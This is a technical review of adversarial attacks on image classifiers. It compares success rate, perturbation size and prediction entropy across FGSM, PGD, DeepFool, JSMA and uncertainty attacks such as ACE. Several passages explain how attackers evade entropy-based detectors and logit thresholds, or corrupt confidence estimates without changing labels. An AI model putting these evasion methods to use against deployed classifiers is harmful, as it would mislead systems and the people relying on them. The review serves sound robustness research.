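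Paiton and colleagues' result is about distance, but a simple calculation relates distance to confidence. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 on the original image, the boundary is 0.2 away in L2, and the attack has a budget of 0.5. If the lead changes at a constant rate of 10/0.2 = 50 per unit of distance, the attack can go 0.3 past the boundary and give the wrong class a lead of 15. If training moves the boundary to 0.4, the rate falls to 10/0.4 = 25, and the attack can go only 0.1 past the boundary, for a lead of 2.5. The attack still succeeds, but with 92% confidence and an entropy of 0.39 bits in the two-class case. With the ordinary model's lead of 15, the entropy would be practically zero.

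This reasoning applies to attacks that use their full budget. DeepFool should produce marginal successes on either model, and a Carlini-Wagner attack with no size limit can reach the same κ on both by making a larger change to the image. Comparing how confidently two models fail is therefore informative only if the attack, its stopping rule and its budget are the same for both.

### Are marginal successes easier to undo?

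A small disturbance can undo an attack that has a small logit margin. In the example with a rate of 50, suppose DeepFool leaves an image with a wrong-class lead of 0.2, and someone then adds random noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per colour value, or about 2.5 steps on the usual 0–255 scale, shifts the lead by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the correct label returns about 34% of the time. With a lead of 5, the shift would have to be ten standard deviations, which practically never happens.

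Saving the image to a file can be enough to undo a marginal attack. An ordinary image file holds whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the attacker has to round each altered value. Carlini and Wagner note that rounding rarely affects FGSM with a budget of 0.1, but their own changes were so small that they couldn't ignore it. Their untargeted attack on ImageNet had a mean L2 size of 0.32. If a perturbation of that size were spread evenly over the 268,203 colour values of an image, each value would change by about a sixth of one step, and rounding would erase all of it. Real perturbations are uneven, so part of the change survives. When rounding spoiled an attack, Carlini and Wagner repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and this never failed.

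Rounding can affect examples with small perturbations as well as those with small margins. To isolate the effect of the margin, a researcher could group successful examples of similar perturbation size by logit margin, apply the same noise, blur or JPEG compression to every group, and count how many in each keep their wrong label.

The best available measurements concern occlusion, where a mask hides part of the image. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slid a small dark square across CIFAR-10 images and recorded the network's prediction at each position. Their measure, sliding mask confidence entropy, is the average of the prediction entropies over all n positions:

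H_SMCE = (1/n) Σ_i H(p⁽ⁱ⁾)

Here p⁽ⁱ⁾ is the list of class probabilities when the mask is at position i. Each term is the ordinary prediction entropy for a partly hidden image. The measure doesn't include the entropy of the unmasked image.

They compared 1,800 clean images with examples from nine attacks, 200 per attack. The values for adversarial examples were generally higher. Those for BIM, PGD and Auto-PGD were close to the values for clean images, while DeepFool's and JSMA's stood out. A detector that flags images above a threshold shows the same pattern. With a ResNet-18 of 96% accuracy and a 7-by-7 mask, it classified images as clean or attacked with the following accuracy:

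| Attack | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|
| JSMA | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 90.0% |
| FGSM | 85.5% |
| PGD | 76.0% |
| BIM | 62.5% |

The precision and recall imply that each test had equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so guessing would score 50%. The detection accuracies are somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues tried several thresholds for each attack and reported the best result. With a less accurate ResNet-18 (80.8%), detection accuracy fell to 73.5% for DeepFool and 52% for BIM. They explain that a weaker network is less certain about clean images too, so the two groups overlap more.

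The contrast between DeepFool and the iterative attacks fits the idea that marginal successes are fragile. But Li and colleagues' measure can't establish fragility, because it averages uncertainty over the mask positions and doesn't track how the prediction changes. If a network were certain of "cat" at half of the mask positions and certain of "dog" at the other half, the measure would be zero even though the label kept switching. An adversarial example with an entropy of 1 bit before masking would score 1 bit if the mask changed nothing. DeepFool's high values could therefore come partly from images whose predictions were uncertain before masking. Subtracting the unmasked entropy would remove this effect, and counting label changes would measure fragility directly.

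Li and colleagues give examples in which masking made the predictions for an adversarial image unstable while the clean image kept its label, so some of the fragility is real. How much of it depends on the logit margin is still unknown, and a result for occlusion may not hold for noise or compression.

### Entropy inside the network

A second 2025 study, *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, also found lower entropy under attack, but measured it in a hidden layer, before the network produces any class scores. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2025) applied the softmax function to the outputs of all neurons in the layer, as if they were logits, and computed the entropy of the result. This layer-wise entropy is high when activity is spread evenly over the neurons and low when a few neurons dominate.

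Sun and colleagues studied seven networks under targeted universal perturbations. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, clean and attacked images had similar entropy in the early layers, but the attacked images had clearly lower entropy in the deepest layers. They infer that the perturbation contains strong features that drown out those of the original image.

A successful attack with low layer-wise entropy isn't necessarily confident. The class logits depend on how the final layer weights each neuron, so a single dominant neuron could raise the logits of two classes equally. The model would then be nearly tied between them, and its prediction would have at least 1 bit of entropy even though the hidden layer's entropy is low.

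An attacker can also avoid this drop in entropy. Sun and colleagues added a term to the attack's objective that rewards high layer-wise entropy, and varied its weight. On the ResNet-50, clean images had an average entropy of 7.1 (the paper doesn't give units). The ordinary attack lowered this to 5.62 and reached its target on 76.4% of images. With equal weight on both goals, entropy was 7.07, almost the clean value, and the success rate was still 75.9%. Success fell substantially, to 56.8%, only when the attacker pushed entropy well above the clean value, to 7.43.

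Sun and colleagues' defence, which retrains the network on low-entropy images with their correct labels, still kept the success rate of these modified attacks below 1%. The defence can therefore work even when layer-wise entropy no longer reveals the attack. For untargeted universal perturbations, they show the entropy distribution for only one network, a VGG19. Layer-wise entropy didn't clearly separate clean from attacked images on that network, even though the attack changed 94% of its labels.

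## When entropy misleads

Sun and colleagues kept entropy close to its clean value by changing the attack. Entropy can also change when the input stays the same, because it depends on the scale of the model's logits.

### Temperature

Suppose a three-class model outputs logits of 4, 2 and 0 for an image. The probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the entropy is 0.64 bits. Dividing all the logits by 4 gives 1, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities are now 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and the entropy rises to 1.47 bits, not far below the three-class maximum of 1.58, but the predicted label is the same. Researchers call the divisor the temperature, T.

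Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that entropy rises with temperature for any classifier. With β = 1/T and entropy in nats,

H = log Σ_i exp(βz_i) − β · E[z], and so dH/dβ = −β · Var(z)

where E[z] and Var(z) are the mean and variance of the logits, weighted by the model's probabilities. A variance can't be negative, so entropy falls as β grows and rises as T grows. The only exception is a model whose logits are all equal.

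Suppose two companies release the same network, but one divides the logits by 4. Both versions have the same adversarial examples, but the scaled version's prediction on each one has higher entropy, so its mistakes would seem less confident. The logit margin has the same weakness and falls from 2 to 0.5 in the example above.

Rescaling a model's logits can even change which of two images has the higher entropy. An image with logits of 5, 5 and 0 has an entropy of 1.03 bits, and one with logits of 1.5, 0 and 0 has an entropy of 1.20 bits. If all logits double, the entropy of the first image becomes 1.00 bits and that of the second 0.53 bits. Rescaling doesn't change the images' order by logit margin, because it multiplies both margins by the same factor.

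Grabinski and colleagues found that adversarially trained models are less confident when an attack fools them, but some of that difference could come from the scale of the logits.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measure the mismatch with expected calibration error, which sorts n predictions into bins by confidence:

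ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · | accuracy_b − average confidence_b |

Suppose a model labels 60 images with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 51 of them right (85%), and labels another 40 with a confidence of 0.65 and gets 26 right (65%). Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Guo and colleagues found that a 5-layer network of an older design was well calibrated on CIFAR-100, while a 110-layer ResNet was more accurate but far too confident. They argue that this happens because a network that already labels nearly all its training images correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. The scale of a network's logits therefore depends partly on how it was trained and for how long.

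The usual correction is to choose the temperature that minimises the average of −log p_y on labelled images that the model didn't train on. Mattei and Loureiro show that exactly one temperature does this as long as the model mislabels at least one of those images. If it mislabels none, which can happen by luck in a small set, the average keeps falling as the temperature approaches zero, and the correction makes the model more overconfident.

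Calibrating both models before comparing them removes arbitrary differences in scale. For the two companies' networks, the fitted temperatures would differ by exactly a factor of 4, so the calibrated entropies would agree on every image. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) calibrates every classifier it studies, so that the confident errors it finds aren't just a result of poor calibration.

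But calibration on clean images doesn't make a model's confidence meaningful on attacked ones. Guo and colleagues assume that the calibration and test images come from the same distribution, and an attacker breaks that assumption. A model that is perfectly calibrated on clean images is still wrong on every successful adversarial example, whatever its confidence.

Calibrated models also differ in entropy for reasons unrelated to the attack. A calibrated model with 60% accuracy on clean images has an average confidence of 60% on those images, while one with 95% accuracy averages 95%. The less accurate model will usually have higher entropy before any attack, so researchers should report clean entropy alongside entropy under attack.

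An attack may need a different temperature from the one used to report entropy. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) found that badly calibrated text classifiers looked robust because of gradient masking, and that attacks succeeded once the attacker adjusted the temperature. Temperature never changes the predicted label, so an evaluator can measure entropy at one fixed temperature and still let the attacker search with others.

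### Beyond full confidence

Calibration can't help when an attack has pushed confidence so high that raising the logit further doesn't change it. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, altered a photograph of an arctic fox to raise a ResNet-50's logit for "radio". Three versions had top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000, but the network's confidence in "radio" was 1 for all three. Among genuine images in the ImageNet validation set, the highest logit was about 52 for any class and about 23 for "radio".

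Confidence never reaches 1 in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic a two-class model's confidence rounds to exactly 1 once the logit margin exceeds about 17. The entropy is then practically zero. A very high temperature would make the three radio images distinguishable again, but a temperature fitted on genuine images, whose logits stay below 52, would be much too low to do this.

Ozbulak and colleagues also made strong adversarial examples look weak. They raised the logits of two target classes together, always raising the lower one more. Both logits grew far beyond those of the other 998 classes, but the network's confidence stayed near 0.6. If the second class has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits and the logit margin is 0.41, so the example would look like a marginal success by both measures. This is misleading for an untargeted attacker, because the near-tie is between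 two wrong classes. To see how far behind the true class is, the attacker could measure the gap between its logit and the predicted class's logit.

The paper compares the method to the Carlini-Wagner attack, but that attack favours outputs in which the top class leads the runner-up, so it discourages ties between the two.

Researchers tested whether confidence reflects an adversarial example's strength by measuring transfer, or how well examples made on one network work on another. They took 2,500 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all labelled correctly, made adversarial examples on each network, and tried them on the other two after each of 500 steps. For examples made on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-50, VGG-16's confidence jumped to 100% almost immediately when the attack raised one class, but transfer kept improving long after that. When the attack raised two classes,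 confidence stayed near 60% while transfer kept rising. The other pairs of networks showed the same overall pattern.

The experiment shows that confidence, and therefore entropy, can't track an attack's progress after the first few steps, but it doesn't show that high logits cause transfer. The attack had no limit on perturbation size, apart from keeping pixel values valid, so later images may have transferred better because they had changed more. Ozbulak and colleagues expected a penalty on size to leave the results for logits and confidence unchanged, but report no test of this. They also removed the 200 to 500 examples per pair that hadn't transferred by the last step, so the transfer rate was bound to reach 100%.

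### Logit thresholds

If no genuine image produces a logit of 4,000, a defender can reject any image that does. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, set a separate threshold for each class at

Q₃ + k · (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the lower and upper quartiles of the winning logit among correctly labelled training images. With k = 3, the rule wrongly rejected at most 0.07% of genuine images on any of the five combinations of network and dataset they tested. They then raised or lowered k for each network until it rejected no genuine image in the training or test set.

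They report that this covers 26% of the "adversarial space" for handwritten digits, 68% for CIFAR-10 and up to 89% for ImageNet. Each figure is the share of the logit range, from zero to the highest logit an attack reached, that lies above the threshold. It is not a detection rate, although the paper's table presents it as the approximate share of adversarial examples detected. If the threshold is 50 and the highest adversarial logit is 4,000, the coverage is 99%, but an attack that always stops at a logit of 40 would never be detected.

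Ordinary attacks often stay below such thresholds. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, found that the highest logit on handwritten digits averaged 16.5 for clean images, 10.8 under BIM, 8.8 under FGSM and 3.4 under DeepFool. A rule that rejects unusually high logits would therefore miss most of these adversarial examples. They suggest that lowering the other classes' logits is easier than raising the target's.

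Their alternative is a small network that takes all the logits and predicts whether the label is correct. On CIFAR-10, it separated correctly labelled clean images from BIM examples with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.14 for softmax confidence. But it was trained on examples from the same attacks, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a new attack.

The logit values in the ImageNet experiments come from networks designed between 2012 and 2015, so a researcher would have to measure a recent model's logits before setting a threshold for it. The rounding problem affects any softmax output computed with limited precision, regardless of the network's age.

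A large margin doesn't guarantee a stable prediction either. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) prove that a two-class model can have an arbitrarily large margin at some input while its logits change arbitrarily fast nearby. This is an existence result, so it doesn't show how often trained networks behave this way.

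### Attacks on uncertainty itself

Some attackers want to distort a model's confidence without changing its predicted labels. For example, a lender might approve only the applicants with the highest predicted probability of repaying. An attacker who raises that probability for the wrong applicants can cause large losses without lowering the model's accuracy.

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduces such an attack, called ACE. ACE takes one signed gradient step, as FGSM does, to lower the model's confidence when the predicted label is correct and to raise it when the label is wrong. If the step would change the label, ACE halves it and tries again, and after 15 failures it returns the original image.

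One way to measure how much an attack damages a model's confidence estimates is to rank images from most to least confident, compute the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on, and average these rates. Suppose a model labels three images correctly with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and a fourth wrongly with 0.6. The error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 6%. If an attack raises the confidence of the wrong prediction to 0.95, the rates become 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 52%, although three of the four labels are still right.

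The table shows this average on ImageNet for a black-box version of ACE with a budget of 0.05 per pixel value. (The paper multiplies the averages by 1,000, so the ResNet-50 figures appear there as 69.9 and 456.6.)

| Model | Measure of confidence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Softmax confidence | 7.0% | 45.7% |
| Five ResNet-50s, averaged | Softmax confidence | 6.4% | 38.1% |
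| MobileNetV2 | Softmax confidence | 9.0% | 31.8% |
| MobileNetV2, 30 runs with dropout | Predictive entropy | 9.5% | 27.5% |

ResNet-50's accuracy was 76.01% both before and after the ACE attack. ACE's success rate over initially correct images is therefore zero. Over all images it is 24%, the same as with no attack. The attack might not show up in mean entropy either, because ACE raises uncertainty on correct predictions and lowers it on wrong ones. It would show up if entropy were reported separately for the two groups.

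Galil and El-Yaniv emphasise how small the changes can be. A budget of 0.0005 doubled ResNet-50's average error rate, to 14.2%. But that budget is only about an eighth of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered image in that format would erase the attack. A budget of 0.005, a little over one step, is a more realistic threat and raised the average error rate to 43.7%.

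ACE needs the true labels because it must know which predictions to make less confident. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) credits Galil and El-Yaniv with the first attack on uncertainty and describes later ones that need no labels. An over-confidence attack lowers uncertainty on every input. An under-confidence attack raises it, which could disrupt a medical system that uses uncertainty to decide whether a patient's data are sufficient for a diagnosis.

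Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, attacked in both directions at once. They used a small Bayesian neural network trained on handwritten digits. A Bayesian neural network averages its predictions over a probability distribution of weights instead of using one fixed set. Before the attack, the network's predictive entropy was generally low for digits and higher for images of the letters A to J, which it had never seen, so a user could reject most of the letters by discarding high-entropy images.

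The attack raises a digit's entropy by moving the network's average prediction towards equal probability for all ten classes, and lowers a letter's entropy by moving the prediction towards certainty in one class. Raising entropy was easier than lowering it. The two groups' entropies became almost indistinguishable with an L2 budget of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this budget allows a change of only about 0.018 per pixel when spread evenly.

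Arce and colleagues then kept only the lowest-entropy images from an equal mixture of digits and letters. Accuracy on these images dropped sharply after the attack, however many they kept. Success rate has no clear meaning for the letters, since no digit is the right label for a letter. The network had only ten neurons in each of its two hidden layers, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

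### Entropy as a detector of attacks

Before these attacks, several research groups had hoped to use uncertainty to detect ordinary adversarial examples. Smith and Gal explain the reasoning in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*. If adversarial images lie far from the training data, a model that represents its uncertainty well should be uncertain about them.

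Predictive entropy is a poor way to measure this kind of uncertainty, because it is also high for a genuine image that is simply ambiguous, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Mutual information separates the two cases. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) credits Houlsby and colleagues with introducing it for this purpose. If a model runs R times with different random weights, or with dropout, and run r gives the probabilities p⁽ʳ⁾ with average p̄, then

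mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/R) Σ_r H(p⁽ʳ⁾)

Suppose every run splits its probability evenly between theAI's two candidate labels, 1 and 7. The predictive entropy H(p̄) and each run's entropy are both 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. If half of the runs instead assign all their probability to 1 and the other half to 7, the predictive entropy is still 1 bit, but the mutual information is now 1 bit because the runs disagree.

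Smith and Gal tested the distinction on blends of two handwritten digits. One method mixed the pixels directly, which produced images unlike any real digit. The other used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, to produce intermediate shapes that still looked like handwriting. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information had a clear peak only for the pixel blends.

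They then attacked a network that distinguishes cats from dogs and tried to separate the attacked images from clean and randomly noisy ones. The table shows the AUROC at the smaller of their two budgets. A higher value means the attacked images tended to have higher uncertainty.

| Attack | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| BIM with momentum | 0.05 | 0.66 |
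| Single-step gradient attack | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Entropy's AUROC of 0.07 means that the attacked image had lower entropy than the clean one in about 93% of pairs. A detector that flagged low entropy would therefore have separated BIM images from clean images better than mutual information did, although Smith and Gal conclude that only mutual information is useful here.

Adversarial examples can have higher or lower entropy than clean images, depending on the attack. In Aigrain and Detyniecki's CIFAR-10 tests, low confidence identified DeepFool examples with an AUROC of 0.95, but the classifier was usually more confident on BIM examples than on clean images. A detector that flags low entropy would catch BIM examples but miss DeepFool ones. Flagging both high and low entropy would also reject many clean images, since a good classifier is confident about most of them.

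Mutual information can't exceed predictive entropy, so an attack that drives entropy towards zero does the same to mutual information. Smith and Gal also found regions where a dropout network was confident about meaningless images. Combining several dropout networks reduced these regions but wasn't guaranteed to remove them.

These detection results come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for inputs that fool both it and the classifier, and Ozbulak and colleagues concede that such an attacker could get past their logit thresholds. In a fair test, therefore, the attacker knows about the detector, and an attack counts as successful only if the model mislabels the image and the detector lets it through. The results should also include the detector's false-alarm rate, because a detector that rejects every image would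 stop every attack.

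## Where the three metrics disagree

Two attacks can succeed equally often while one changes the images four times as much. Yu, Dong and Chen (2018), in *ASP*, ran three untargeted attacks on a small convolutional network that labelled 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly:

| Attack | Success rate | Pixels altered | Perturbation degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGM | 92.4% | 71.85% | 20.63% |
| BIM | 99.0% | 63.78% | 13.64% |
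| DeepFool | 98.9% | 65.92% | 3.41% |

FGM here refers to FGSM. Perturbation degree is the sum of the changes divided by the sum of the image's pixel values, so it measures relative change in the L1 norm.

The success rates of BIM and DeepFool differ by only 0.1 percentage points, or ten images in 10,000, but BIM's perturbation degree is four times DeepFool's. Counting altered pixels would not show this difference, because DeepFool altered slightly more pixels than BIM but changed each one much less.

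FGM made the largest changes and succeeded least often. Yu and colleagues expect more perturbation to mean more success, so they take this result as a sign that the usual metrics are incomplete. It is reasonable to expect this of one well-run attack as its perturbation limit increases, but two attacks can make the same amount of change to very different pixels. On their own metric, which relates the change on the 50 most sensitive pixels to the total change, FGM scores 5.6%, BIM 10.1% and DeepFool 17.9%.

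Part of the fourfold gap comes from the budget chosen for BIM, which is a fixed-budget attack, while DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that works. Running BIM at smaller budgets would show how much of the gap is due to the attacks themselves. DeepFool's smaller perturbations also took more computing time, 44.3 seconds per 1,000 images compared with 7.65 for BIM.

Yu and colleagues didn't measure entropy. Given the stopping rules, DeepFool's successful examples would probably have had higher entropy than BIM's, so an attacker who needs a confident mistake might accept BIM's larger perturbations.

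### All three measurements on handwritten digits

Wei and colleagues reported all three measurements in 2018. Their networks and attacks are now outdated, but they published enough numbers to test their conclusions about entropy.

They first ran untargeted FGSM on the 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, at three budgets:

| True digit | Success rate at ε = 0.2 | Mean entropy at 0.05 (bits) | At 0.1 | At 0.2 |
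|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2% | 1.46 | 2.72 | 2.97 |
| 1 | 99.5% | 1.96 | 2.82 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 77.1% | 0.54 | 1.37 | 2.44 |
| 3 | 82.2% | 1.47 | 2.64 | 3.06 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 1.30 | 2.54 | 3.12 |
| 5 | 86.5% | 1.06 | 2.16 | 2.89 |
| 6 | 95.9% | 1.24 | 2.30 | 2.96 |
| 7 | 88.3% | 0.93 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 84.2% | 2.17 | 3.02 | 3.11 |
| 9 | 99.1% | 2.26 | 3.00 | 3.12 |

Without an attack, prediction entropy was around 10⁻⁷ bits. At a perturbation budget of 0.2, it was close to the ten-class maximum of 3.32 bits for most digits. For the 1s, mean entropy was 3.27 bits, which means the network's average confidence was at most about 19%, compared with 10% for a blind guess. FGSM changed nearly every label, but the network gave the new label only slightly more probability than the other nine.

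A network's prediction entropy can be close to its maximum on each image even when it gives most images of a digit the same wrong label. Here, the network classified 52.4% of the 1s as 8s and 69.1% of the 0s as 5s.

This result doesn't carry over to FGSM in general. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a maxout network with FGSM, the network's average confidence in its mistakes was 97.6%. The mean entropy of those mistakes was therefore at most 0.24 bits, less than a tenth of what Wei and colleagues measured for most digits. Entropy under attack evidently depends at least as much on the network as on the attack.

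The near-uniform predictions are also hard to reconcile with the logits in Wei and colleagues' other experiment, where one class led another by 1,485 on an unperturbed image of a 1. For an entropy of 3.27 bits, all ten logits have to lie within about two units of each other. If the two experiments used the same network, FGSM must have almost eliminated very large differences between logits on many images. The paper doesn't discuss this.

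Repeating the FGSM step raised the success rate sharply. For the 2s, the hardest digit, it rose from 2.6% after one step to 75.1% after three and 92.4% after five. Wei and colleagues give the step size as 0.005, which may be a misprint for 0.05. At 0.005, five steps could change no pixel by more than 0.025, yet the attack succeeded on over 92% of the images of every digit, while a single step of 0.05 succeeded on less than 35% for any digit. They report no entropy for the repeated attack, so we can't tell whether the extra steps made the wrong predictions more confident.

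Wei and colleagues then ran targeted JSMA with a limit of 15% of the pixels. These are the results for all 1,135 images of a 1:

| Target label | Success rate | Pixels altered | Mean entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 97.0% | 2.9% | 0.067 |
| 2 | 85.6% | 5.0% | 0.069 |
| 3 | 83.8% | 6.6% | 0.068 |
| 7 | 68.6% | 6.6% | 0.050 |
| 9 | 51.0% | 9.3% | 0.048 |
| 5 | 50.2% | 10.2% | 0.064 |
| 4 | 41.5% | 10.1% | 0.030 |
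| 6 | 3.0% | 14.8% | 0.017 |
| 0 | 0.1% | 15.0% | 0.026 |

Success rate and perturbation size agree almost perfectly here, because targets with higher success rates tend to have smaller average perturbations. The rank correlation is −0.98, where −1 would mean exactly reversed orders. Some of that agreement arises because the average size includes failed attempts, with all the pixels they altered. The table's average for target 4 is more than three times the average for target 8. But if every failure altered the full 15% of pixels, as the average for target 0 suggests, then JSMA's successful attacks altered nearly the same share for both targets, about 3% for 4 and 2.5% for 8.

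Swapping the source and target classes can change the success rate a lot. JSMA turned 94.4% of the 9s into 7s but only 20.8% of the 7s into 9s. The easy targets were 2, 3 and 8 after 10 passes through the training data, and 2, 4 and 5 after 30 passes, so a ranking of easy and hard targets describes only one trained network. Under FGSM, networks built in TensorFlow and Theano were more vulnerable than those built in Caffe and Torch.

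### Does average entropy separate strong attacks from weak ones?

In the JSMA table, average entropy seems to separate strong attacks from weak ones, as Wei and colleagues suggest, since its rank correlation with success rate is about 0.88.

The correlation between mean entropy and success rate is weak support, because the averages include failed attacks. If every successful attack had the same entropy and every failed one had zero, mean entropy would be the success rate multiplied by a constant. The correlation would then be perfect, even though entropy added no information beyond the success rate.

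But some failed attacks had nonzero entropy. For target 0, the mean entropy was 0.026 bits, and JSMA succeeded on only one of the 1,135 images, a success rate of 0.001. Entropy over ten classes can't exceed 3.32 bits, so that image added at most 0.003 bits to the mean. The other 0.023 bits or more came from images that never reached the target.

The same kind of arithmetic is more informative for target 8. Even if the failures had zero entropy, the successes had an average entropy of at most 0.069 bits. A near-tie between the top two classes has an entropy of about 1 bit or more, so at most about 7% of the successes can have been near-ties. JSMA stops at the first success, but its large steps tend to move the image well past the decision boundary.

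Success rate and prediction entropy are less closely related under FGSM, with a rank correlation of 0.63 across the ten digits at ε = 0.2. The attack had its third-lowest success rate on the 8s, but their entropy was higher than that of the 0s and 6s, on which the attack succeeded far more often.

The results at ε = 0.05 are stronger evidence against the claim that failed attacks have low entropy. The success rate was below 35% for every digit, yet the mean entropy for the 9s was 2.26 bits. Even if 35% of the 9s had succeeded with the maximum entropy of 3.32 bits each, they would have contributed only 1.16 bits to that mean, so the failures must have averaged at least 1.69 bits. Wei and colleagues observed low entropy in failed JSMA attacks, but the pattern does not hold for all attacks.

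FGSM at 0.05 was a weak attack on the 9s and produced an average prediction entropy of 2.26 bits, while JSMA from 1 to 8 succeeded 97% of the time and produced 0.067 bits. No single threshold on average entropy could correctly separate the weak attack from the strong one here and also separate FGSM at 0.05 from FGSM at 0.2.

Wei and colleagues partly concede this. They write that high success and high entropy have no linear correlation under JSMA, partly because of its large steps. They also call an attack strong if it succeeds with high confidence, which means low entropy, although their FGSM analysis links high entropy to successful attacks. A narrower claim still holds, which is that for each digit on a fixed network, FGSM's mean entropy rose as the budget grew.

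### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

A more recent experiment also produced high entropy under attack, but with a low success rate. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The network picked a label for each training image and received a reward of 1 if the label was correct. Half of the time, it picked the label uniformly at random to encourage exploration.

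By the paper's formula, a correct guess produces the same update as ordinary cross-entropy training and a wrong guess produces none, so the new method skips many updates, particularly on images the network often gets wrong. The new method also used 2,000 passes through the data instead of 100, so the two kinds of network differ in training length as well as method.

On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network trained this way kept an accuracy of 55.8% under PGD, compared with 5.0% for an ordinary one, and lost only about two points of clean accuracy. Its predictions under attack also had higher entropy. But the advantage nearly vanished in other tests:

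| Attack | Norm and budget | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 250 steps | L2, 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% |
| PGD images made on the ordinary network | L2, 7.0 | 5.8% | 8.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps | L∞, 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% |
| PGD, 100 steps | L∞, 16/255 | 0.3% | 4.2% |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 7.0, no norm given | 15.4% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | 7.0, no norm given | 11.6% | 12.0% |

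The last two rows come from AutoAttack, and their budget almost certainly differs from the one in the first row. If it were 7.0 in L2, Auto-PGD would have left the ordinary network three times as accurate as plain PGD did, although Auto-PGD is generally the stronger attack. If it were 7.0 in L∞, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the attacker could replace every image entirely. A budget of 7/255 in L∞ would fit the results, since PGD left the ordinary network with 47.9% accuracy at 4/255 and 13.4% at 8/255, but this is an inference that Zou and colleagues don't state.

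The Square Attack figures probably don't describe that attack alone either. Standard AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and gives each one only the images that the earlier attacks failed to break. The accuracies that Zou and colleagues report never rise from one attack to the next, and they are identical for the second and third attacks on every network, as they would be if the figures were cumulative. If so, Square Attack broke about 2% of the test images after the gradient attacks had failed on them.

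The drop from 55.8% under PGD to 16.7% under Auto-PGD isn't a fair comparison. A better one is between PGD's L2 test, which left 55.8% robust accuracy at a budget of 7.0, and its L∞ test at 16/255, which left 4.2%. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L∞ budget of 16/255 allows an L2 norm of at most (16/255) × √3072 = 3.5, so every image from the L∞ test also lies within the L2 budget. If both tests used the same network, its robust accuracy at that L2 budget can't exceed 4.2%, and the L2 attack missed adversarial examples for about half of the test images.

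Transfer attacks support the same conclusion without any conversion between norms. PGD images made on the ordinary network, within the same L2 budget of 7.0, reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.3%. They were far more effective than images made using the reinforcement-learning network's own gradients.

Zou and colleagues largely accept this. They conclude that reinforcement learning disrupts the search for adversarial examples without removing them, an effect called gradient masking. Their gradient measurements help explain how. On the ordinary network, the gradients at successive PGD steps pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. On the network trained with reinforcement learning, it was about −0.2, so later steps often undid earlier ones. They also prove an upper limit on how much the loss can grow along a given PGD path, but this doesn't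 rule out another path that raises the loss more.

PGD seems to have worked poorly in their other L2 tests too. It left an ordinary ResNet-18 with 46.1% accuracy and an adversarially trained one with only 28.5%. They attribute the 46.1% to the smoother functions that deeper networks learn. But Ravikumar and colleagues fooled ResNet-18 networks on the same dataset with Carlini-Wagner changes averaging less than 0.2 in L2, a small fraction of 7.0, so it is more likely that PGD's search failed.

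### Retained uncertainty or a stalled attack?

Zou and colleagues interpret higher entropy under attack as a sign that the model remains uncertain instead of making an overconfident mistake. In their example, an ordinary network might output probabilities of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 for three classes (an entropy of 0.16 bits), while a reinforcement-learning network might output 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 (1.57 bits). If the true class is one of the two less probable ones, the attack succeeds against both networks, but only marginally against the second, whereas the first is confident in its wrong answer.

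A stalled attack would also produce high entropy. If PGD's steps keep cancelling out, the image may cross the decision boundary only slightly and stay there, leaving the network's prediction uncertain. Zou and colleagues give a similar explanation, attributing the higher entropy to slow growth of the wrong class's logit. Their conclusion that the network stays uncertain "even when misclassifying" goes further than the evidence, because they observed this under an attack that was working badly.

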